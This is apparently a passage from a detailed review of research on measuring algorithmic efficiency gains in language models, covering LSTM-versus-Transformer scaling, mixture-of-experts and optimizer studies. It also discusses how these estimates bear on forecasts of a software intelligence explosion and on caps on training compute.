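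The current version gives exponents of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the improvements that separate them seem, together, to give roughly the same gain at every scale. If real, the difference of 0.004 would raise the gain 1.7-fold over five orders of magnitude of compute, but the runs are too small to distinguish it from zero. Changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW also had little effect on the slope, although the SGD runs were less stable.

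The LSTM falls further behind the modern Transformer as compute grows. In the first version, the Transformer is 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that an algorithmic gain depends on scale.

### From small runs to the frontier of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they assign to a leading model of 2023. They combined the gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, the gain from Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data (which they calculated from a formula), and the gain from the uniform improvements.

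| Version | LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | Change of balance | Uniform gains | Total | Scale-dependent share, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (November 2025) | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× | 89% |
| Current (November 2026) | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× | 88% |

The factors are rounded, so their products differ slightly from the totals. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives 6,930-fold and a share of "close to 90%", but the lower total is more recent.

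In the current version, the two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300-fold, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360.

In the current abstract, Gundlach and colleagues claim to account for most of the gains. This is true on a logarithmic scale, where 3,360-fold is 81% of the way to 22,000-fold, but a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. The gap in the first version was smaller, at 3.18-fold, and they suggested that it came from better data, better tokenizers and many minor innovations. The 22,000-fold total is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' first estimate implies a total of 7,400-fold, which would leave a gap of only 2.2-fold.

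### Compute growth that looks like invention

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year while developers keep using the same modern Transformer recipe, which has an exponent of 0.093, all of the improvement comes from compute.

An analyst who measures progress against an older method with exponent α_ref will still find a growing gain. By the earlier formula for two curves with different exponents, the apparent yearly gain is

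4.1^(0.093/α_ref − 1)

With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, the yearly gain factor is 4.1^0.388, or 1.73, which would be 73% a year. With the Transformer's own exponent, the factor is 1, which means no progress. A historical fit that gives LSTMs and Transformers a single exponent would probably land between the two. With an exponent of 0.08, it would show a gain of 26% a year even though the recipe never changed.

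Gundlach and colleagues report an efficiency gain of 63% a year over the LSTM for a series of increasingly large modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts. With the published exponents, the formula gives 73% using the newer models' compute and 48% using the LSTMs' compute. With the older-style Transformer's exponent of 0.089, it gives 59%. The published figure is roughly consistent with the formula, but the rounded exponents do not reproduce it exactly, and rounding explains only part of the difference.

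The same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, and so gains 0% a year by that comparison. If the reference is instead a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule exactly, the formula for the change of balance implies that the gain at least doubles every year above 10^23 FLOP.

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison and how compute changes over the period. Gundlach and colleagues warn that someone could keep measuring exponential progress relative to a fixed old method even if current methods had stopped improving. The warning is sound, but the 0% in the example follows from assuming a constant twofold gain. It shows only what happens when methods don't change and doesn't measure how much developers have improved them.

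The saving is real for anyone training at that scale. If the extrapolation is right, matching the 2023 model with an LSTM would take thousands of times more compute. But the total doesn't show that inventions arrived steadily, or that a small run would save as much.

### The gain with compute held fixed

Forethought used the first version of the paper to estimate how much the gain would have grown without larger training runs. With the historical growth in compute, the first version gives a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM by 2025. The Transformer accounts for about 846-fold, the change of balance for nearly 10-fold, and uniform improvements for the rest. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought estimates a 155-fold gain.

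Averaged over 2017 to 2025, the first total means efficiency doubled about every 7 months, and the second means it doubled about every 13 months. Both rates depend on the start year. The first version spreads its own 6,930-fold total over 2012 to 2023, which gives 2.23-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 months. The rate at fixed compute also depends on the compute budget, since the Transformer's advantage is smaller at 10^16 FLOP than at 10^18 and larger at 10^20.

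Without growth in compute, about half of the gain would remain on a logarithmic scale (155-fold out of 21,400-fold), even though about 90% of it is classed as scale-dependent. This is because the Transformer's whole contribution counts as scale-dependent, although much of its advantage was already available at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought points out that the Transformer also supplies nearly all of the 155-fold gain. Without it, progress at fixed compute would look far slower than a doubling every 13 months.

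The 155-fold figure is approximate. One passage in the first version gives only 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP, less than its estimate of 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law. This is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap between LSTMs and Transformers that the same version reports, at a loss the Transformer reaches with far less than 10^18 FLOP. The 155-fold figure fits the experiments better, but the current version reports a smaller Transformer gain, which would probably reduce it.

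### How much weight the slopes can bear

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 11.2 million. Training that Transformer on 40 tokens per parameter took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in slope have large effects when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, and the two curves stayed the same where Gundlach and colleagues measured them, the Transformer's advantage would be half as large after five orders of magnitude. At 0.075, it would be smaller by a factor of 5.5. The fitted floor adds to the uncertainty. The best Transformer's loss was still about two units above the assumed floor of 1.9, so the runs never came close to the region where the floor would visibly affect the loss.

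Tuning is a more serious concern for the LSTM than for the Transformer, because researchers have spent years studying how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took their LSTM settings from earlier research, and these included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the LSTM's fitted exponent, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is more than the whole gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer in the smallest runs. If another setting were increasingly wrong as the models grew, it would flatten the LSTM's slope and make a gain that is the same at every scale look scale-dependent.

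Some evidence points the other way. The Transformer's exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found using the same tokenizer. A one-layer LSTM did better than a two-layer one at both the smallest and the largest size tested, so using a single layer probably didn't handicap the LSTM within that range. The 128-token passages may even favor the LSTM, since a Transformer can directly use any earlier token and should gain more from longer passages.

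The experiments also had narrow coverage. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and they tested most of the Transformer improvements across scales only as a bundle. If the gain from one improvement grew with scale while the gain from another shrank, the bundle's gain could still look uniform. The estimated Transformer gain at 2023 compute halved between the two versions of the paper. The estimated gain from upgrading the older-style Transformer to the modern one rose from about 1.3-fold to 2.7-fold, based on individual training runs in the current version.

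A sensitivity analysis in the current version gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even the low end is well above the hundredfold ceiling for small runs, so the conclusion that the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens with compute is much better supported than any particular total. Whether scale-dependent gains explain most of the historical record depends on how far the fitted slopes continue, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

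### Sorting methods by the compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied the same question by sorting methods into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent methods give large benefits in big runs but little benefit, or harm, in small ones.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated each method's gain from the paper that introduced it or from later comparisons. For the Transformer, they used machine translation, where a small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched an earlier system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold saving. A larger one needed 52 times less compute to match a combination of several models. They therefore put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. They put mixture-of-experts at 7- to 11-fold and sparse attention, in which each token looks at only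 some of the earlier ones, at 4.8- to 7-fold. For two compute-independent methods, layer normalization and rotary position embeddings (RoPE, a way of encoding each token's position), they estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each.

Multiplying all of these estimates together gives the compute-dependent methods 86–89% of the total gain in logs, almost the same share as in both versions of Gundlach's paper. This match is weaker support than it seems, because most of the estimates apply to one scale and so can't show that a gain grows, and because the classification rests largely on where developers have found each method useful. The gains may also overlap. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the researchers, puts the compute-dependent share at "perhaps ~99%", which is too high on this logarithmic measure.

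Sanderson and colleagues ran their own test at two scales, training versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and adding one method at a time. The gain is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needed. In multi-query attention, all attention heads share one set of keys and values.

| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50M parameters | Gain, 110M parameters |
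|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| RoPE | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model's performance and barely hurt the larger one's, as the classification predicts. But the gain from the three methods classified as compute-independent fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, these methods also depend on scale, and they help less as models grow. The paper describes the larger model's gains as slightly smaller and still classifies the methods as compute-independent.

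Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, its gain should be above 1, but the results table gives 0.964. The experiment is best treated as a demonstration of how to test for scale dependence.

Josephson concludes from the study that the largest advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also observes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though fewer groups can now afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Results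 for the Transformer offer some support for Davidson's objection. In the runs by Gundlach and colleagues, it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, a difference that a careful small experiment would detect. But other studies have found LSTMs ahead at small scale, so even this result depends on the details of the models.

### Mixture-of-experts, twofold or sevenfold

The 0% yearly gain against dense Transformers depends on treating mixture-of-experts as a twofold improvement at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not train such models because routing tokens among experts is hard to get right at small scale. In the current version, they cite several studies and settle on a gain of at most twofold. One study found slightly less than twofold, another suggested substantially less, and a third found larger gains but did not match compute properly. They also acknowledge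 that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might produce gains that depend on scale, but place these methods outside the period they cover.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group studied the newer designs directly in *Towards Greater Leverage*, training over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and balance of model size and data separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, so that poor tuning wouldn't bias the comparison. They then measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

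The gain depended mainly on the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token, and was larger when this share was smaller. Expert size also mattered, with the largest gain at intermediate sizes. For a given design, the gain grew with compute as a power law, as it does for two scaling curves with different exponents and no floor. At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted formula predicts a more than 7-fold gain for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts.

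To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute per token, so the predicted gain holds at this scale. One pair of models can't confirm that the gain keeps growing with scale, and that part of the claim depends on the fitted curves. The comparison also leaves out the memory needed to store nearly three times as many parameters.

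The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to. Older mixture-of-experts models had fewer, larger experts and activated a larger share of their parameters, so a twofold gain for them is compatible with a sevenfold gain for a sparser design. Twofold could be about right for measuring progress up to 2023. Tian and colleagues provide stronger evidence for current models, because they designed their experiments to measure this gain and tuned both the mixture-of-experts and the dense models.

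If the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale, that would also change the calculation of reference dependence, because the series of mixture-of-experts models would improve every year relative to dense Transformers without any new invention. Forethought therefore argues that the first version of Gundlach's paper understates the role of scale-dependent methods. This seems right for recent years, but the size of the correction is uncertain because estimates of how fast the gain grows vary widely.

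### Optimizers that fade and optimizers that don't

The worry about new optimizers has been that their gains shrink with scale. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and use matrix multiplication to reshape the whole update. Their inventors have often claimed that training needs half as many steps as with AdamW.

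Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these newer optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the claimed advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the matrix-based ones fell from 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest.

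If that decline continued, the gain would soon disappear. But Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings only up to about half a billion parameters, and extrapolated the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, about the size of the whole decline. It also offers explanations in which the decline is real, such as that larger models may learn representations that already provide part of the optimizer's benefit.

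Not all experiments show the same trend. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains persist when researchers correctly transfer settings from small models to large ones. It notes that earlier research on transferring settings mostly covered older optimizers, which would put the newer ones at a disadvantage in large runs.

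*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. These gains look independent of scale, though the fit assumes the loss has no floor and covers a limited range of compute.

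*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* tested optimizers together and found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as compute increased. The advantage of a new optimizer, ADANA, also shrank in one configuration, but after a change to a single setting it grew with scale and reached about 1.4-fold. (The paper calls this a 40% saving, but a 1.4-fold gain cuts compute by 29%.) Whether an optimizer's gain grows or shrinks with scale can therefore depend on a seemingly minor setting.

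Batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, is another such detail. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that optimizers that use only the sign of each update could beat AdamW with large batches, but not in models of 720 million parameters. Two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best at that size. Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed MARS. They attribute much of the disagreement to the fact that the other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments used small batches, which favor methods that average out noise.

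*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, when training with Muon. In small models, about 90% of the reported benefit vanished once the older version of weight decay was tuned equally carefully. The share that remained grew from 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters rose eightfold. The untuned comparison in small models would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit, but dismissing the remainder as negligible would have missed a real gain that was growing with scale.

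Outside language, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. The 15-billion-parameter model was larger than any in the language experiments by Wen and colleagues. But Muon needs more computation and more communication between chips at each step, and its per-step advantage did not translate directly into shorter training times.

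The disputed optimizer gains are mostly between 1.1-fold and 2-fold, which is small compared with the Transformer's extrapolated gain of several hundred-fold. The dispute matters more as a reason for caution about measuring how gains change with scale. The optimizer studies include models 40 times larger than the largest Transformer trained by Gundlach and colleagues, and they compare methods that many researchers know well, yet they still disagree about whether the gains grow, shrink or stay the same. The LSTM comparison has had far less scrutiny and extrapolates much further beyond its data.

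## How the measurement changes forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use the yearly rate of software progress to project what AI will be able to do, so errors in measuring it carry over into their forecasts. They rely heavily on this rate to predict whether AI systems that do AI research would improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, and how long a legal limit on training compute would keep a given capability out of reach. Both predictions depend on how fast software improves when compute doesn't grow, but the historical record comes from years in which compute grew quickly.

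### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop that could begin once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable, or lets the same chips run more of them, and they then improve the software further. If this loop makes progress accelerate without any new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work, which counteracts the acceleration.

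The balance between the two depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so the research done each year is proportional to software efficiency, S. With Q for cumulative research effort,

S = Q^r

dQ/dt ∝ Q^r

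Each doubling of Q then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. At r = 2 it takes half as long, and at r = 0.8 it takes 15% longer. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, progress could still be much faster than today for a while, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it now has employees, but progress would gradually slow down.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort, both in natural-log units. In these units, a 3-fold gain a year is ln 3, or 1.10, and halving the required compute every 8.4 months is 0.99. The Forethought report uses an efficiency doubling time of 6 months, or 1.39 a year, as a compromise between about 8 months for training and about 4 months for running models. It acknowledges that the 4-month figure is probably too fast, since it comes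 from prices that also reflect cheaper hardware and market forces.

### Capability and efficiency

This simple model treats quantity and quality of research as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI objects that the model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading AI scientist. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

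An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If efficiency improves but capability lags, the tasks that only humans can do hold back everything else. If capability improves but efficiency lags, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers they can support stops growing. Each condition has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_E/g_R

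capability returns = k·s·g_H/[(1 − σ)·g_R]

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year), and g_R is the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories (0.86). The rate g_H is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. It has been 1.93 a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth, the share s, to software. The constant k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At its baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The constant σ measures how easily one kind of research task can replace another.

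With these values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. In 95% of them, the efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%, and only the capability condition failed in 7%.

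The efficiency rate, g_E, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while all the other inputs together account for 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli chose his ranges to span the published evidence, so he cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that under one formula economists might use, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed.

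### Four estimates in one average

The efficiency rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The model needs the efficiency of running AI, so the estimate based on the prices of open-weight models gets half the weight. The other three estimates are of training efficiency.

| Estimate | Rate, natural-log units | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
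| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1.09× | 1/6 |

The 0.99 and 0.09 figures cover the same field over the same years. Used alone, 0.99 gives efficiency returns of 1.15, which is enough for an explosion, while 0.09 gives returns of 0.10, which is far too low.

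### Is 0.09 too low?

The 0.09 comes from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Scale-dependent changes supplied all of its 6,930-fold total gain except a factor of about 2.6. Over 11 years, that factor is a growth rate of ln(2.6)/11, or 0.09 a year.

The factor of 2.6 covers only mixture-of-experts (2-fold) and a few changes to the Transformer (1.3-fold). Gundlach and colleagues left out better tokenizers and better data because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Including those estimates, 1.68-fold for tokenizers and up to 3-fold for data, would raise the rate to as much as 0.23 a year. Patel and Han's experiment, which improved recipes and text together at 10^19 FLOP, gives 0.45 a year.

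The factor also leaves out faster training code and ways to run a model with less compute, which would both let the same hardware support more AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, so some of the gains from post-training should also be included in the rate.

A larger problem is that the 0.09 excludes the gains from the Transformer and from Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data. These gains grow with compute, but they remain when compute stops growing. Suppose a developer had the same 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for every training run from 2012 onward. If the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is right, switching from an LSTM to the methods of 2023 would still have given that developer the full 6,930-fold gain, or 0.80 a year. Forethought's estimate of a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, comes to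 0.63 a year.

A rate of 0.09 is therefore too low for progress at fixed compute. The higher figures also have a weakness, because most of their size comes from the Transformer. Progress at fixed compute could be much slower than 0.63 if researchers make no comparable discovery during the forecast period, and faster if they do.

### Is 0.99 too high?

The estimate by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, can include gains that appeared only because newer models used more compute. Those gains would stop in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

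Forethought compares a 7-month doubling time when compute grows with a 13-month one at 10^18 FLOP, which suggests that nearly half of the measured rate might depend on compute growth. Removing that share would lower 0.99 to a little over 0.5. This correction is rough, because it uses small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to adjust a different dataset, and the share would change at another level of compute. The 0.99 also omits post-training, which would make it too low for Tadepalli's purpose.

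The price estimate may also depend on growing compute, because training small models for longer and distilling large ones both lower prices but use more training compute. If training compute were fixed, prices might fall more slowly.

### Dropping an estimate

Tadepalli doesn't report results with each estimate left out, but they can be calculated from the published rates and weights. In the table, the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and research growth stays at 0.86.

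| Estimates used | Efficiency rate | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Without the 0.09 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Without the 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Without either | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| Without the price estimate | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.09 replaced with 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| 0.99 cut in half | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Removing the 0.09 estimate matters more than removing the 0.99 estimate, because 0.99 is already close to the average. Without the 0.09 estimate, roughly 69% of simulations would meet the efficiency condition, up from 56%. The effect of removing the 0.99 estimate depends on how its weight is redistributed. If the price estimate keeps exactly half the weight and the two remaining training estimates share the rest, the returns fall to 0.97, just below the threshold.

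The average is hard to interpret because the 0.09 is one part of the progress that the 0.99 is meant to measure in full, so the two aren't independent measurements of the same quantity. Averaging them amounts to an arbitrary guess about how much of that progress would continue at fixed compute. The result, 0.54, is close to the corrected value suggested by Forethought's comparison, but the method doesn't ensure that.

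The simulations also understate the disagreement between the sources. Tadepalli sets the spread of the efficiency rate by averaging the uncertainty within each source, and ignores how far apart the sources are. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulations practically never draw a rate as low as 0.09, even though it is one of the inputs. If each simulation instead picked one of the four sources at random, according to its weight, and drew from that source's interval, about 57% would meet the efficiency condition, almost the same as before. But a sixth of the simulations would have no realistic chance of an explosion, which makes it more important to find out which source is right.

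The price estimate matters more than the other two because it has more weight, and it is sensitive to the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, their rate for the same science questions was 0.85-fold a year, or −0.16 in natural-log units. Using that rate would lower the efficiency returns to 0.29. The full sample includes models that weren't designed to be cheap for their score, so −0.16 is probably a poor measure of efficiency, but the result still depends heavily on one small dataset.

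Research growth, the denominator, is also uncertain. The 0.86 is the growth of staff at leading laboratories since late 2022. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises it to about 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. Staff across the whole sector grew only 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the returns to about 4.4. It isn't obvious which group of researchers to count, because competing laboratories learn from one another's work. The estimates also cover different periods, since the one by Ho and colleagues starts in 2012 and the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

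Scale dependence also affects the capability condition, but less. The 46% software share in its formula comes from an estimate of algorithmic progress of 1.27 a year. Halving that estimate would lower the share to about 30% and the capability returns from 3.45 to 2.2, which is still well above the threshold.

### Corrections in opposite directions

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argues that earlier forecasts of an intelligence explosion need two corrections. Some assumed that software efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but his best guess is now 10-fold, which would make an explosion more likely. The forecasts also credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this would make an explosion less likely.

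Ho expects the first correction to raise the returns several-fold. With research growth unchanged, the increase is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1-fold. For the second correction, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve the returns and, according to the paper, "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Together, the two corrections nearly cancel, leaving the returns about 5% higher than before. Neither number is well established, so we can conclude only that the corrections could be similar in size.

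Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he doesn't rule it out. Researchers could in principle find methods that help a great deal without larger training runs, though he suspects this is hard, because otherwise they would probably have done it already. Still, AIs doing research might be far more numerous or capable than human researchers, and better training data might continue to improve models at fixed compute.

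Progress from data could also become harder. Forethought notes that much of the recent improvement in data came from removing poor text and paying human experts for better examples. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, because the extra difficulty would be about the same at every later stage. Each stage would take longer as a result, but could still be shorter than the last. The argument depends on the extra difficulty staying constant, because returns would fall if it grew as AI improved.

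Forethought's note on scale-dependent methods argues that scale dependence could lower or raise a forecast. It could lower the forecast because past progress at fixed compute was slower than the usual figures suggest. But if each new level of compute makes a different set of improvements available, past progress is a poor guide and the forecast could be higher. For example, if an intelligence explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10^27 FLOP.

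The case for a lower forecast has better support because it rests on measured differences between methods, even if it extrapolates them a long way, whereas nobody yet knows how many useful methods remain to be found at 10^32 FLOP. There could be many, so low past progress at fixed compute can't rule out an explosion.

### A limit of 10^24 FLOP

Some proposals for slowing the development of dangerous AI would limit the compute of any single training run. Such a cap loses force as software improves, because developers can reach more advanced capabilities without exceeding it. If a capability needs compute C today and the cap is C_cap, the time until it fits under the cap is

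t = ln(C/C_cap)/g

where g is the yearly rate of software progress in natural-log units. Take a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a capability that now needs 10^25, ten times too much. At a 3-fold gain a year, it comes under the cap after ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1 years. At 1.5-fold a year it takes about 5.7 years.

| Yearly software gain | Capability that needs 10^25 FLOP | Capability that needs 10^26 FLOP |
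|---|---|---|
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 1.09× (scale-independent part only) | 26 years | 51 years |

To keep the same capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap on training compute as fast as software efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 3-fold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 within 2.1 years, and it would then restrict many more developers.

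Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. Partly for this reason, it would also ban some AI research, a measure it acknowledges is controversial. Forethought replies that if most past gains came from methods that work better at larger scale, the compute needed would fall more slowly than this when training runs can't grow. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker.

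This is a good reason to doubt the 3-fold rate, but how much to correct it is unclear. The 13-month doubling time applies at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would still get the full benefit of any new method at that scale, and this could be hundreds of times the benefit in a small experiment. The cap would stop the advantage of existing methods from growing, but it wouldn't prevent another discovery as big as the Transformer.

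Some software progress, such as faster training code, doesn't weaken a cap, because it leaves the number of operations unchanged. Distillation can weaken a cap a great deal if larger models already exist to serve as teachers. At Scher's median estimate for catching up with existing models, 16-fold a year, the capability that needs 10^25 FLOP would come under the cap in about 10 months. If the cap took effect before anyone trained a model with that capability, developers would have no such teacher and would probably take longer.

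Forethought draws the opposite lesson for plans that let compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. As runs grew, methods whose gains increase with compute would become easier to notice. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly overlook it. The argument is persuasive for gains of that size, but an optimizer that saves 10% or 20% would still be easy to miss, so the plan might delay many smaller improvements.
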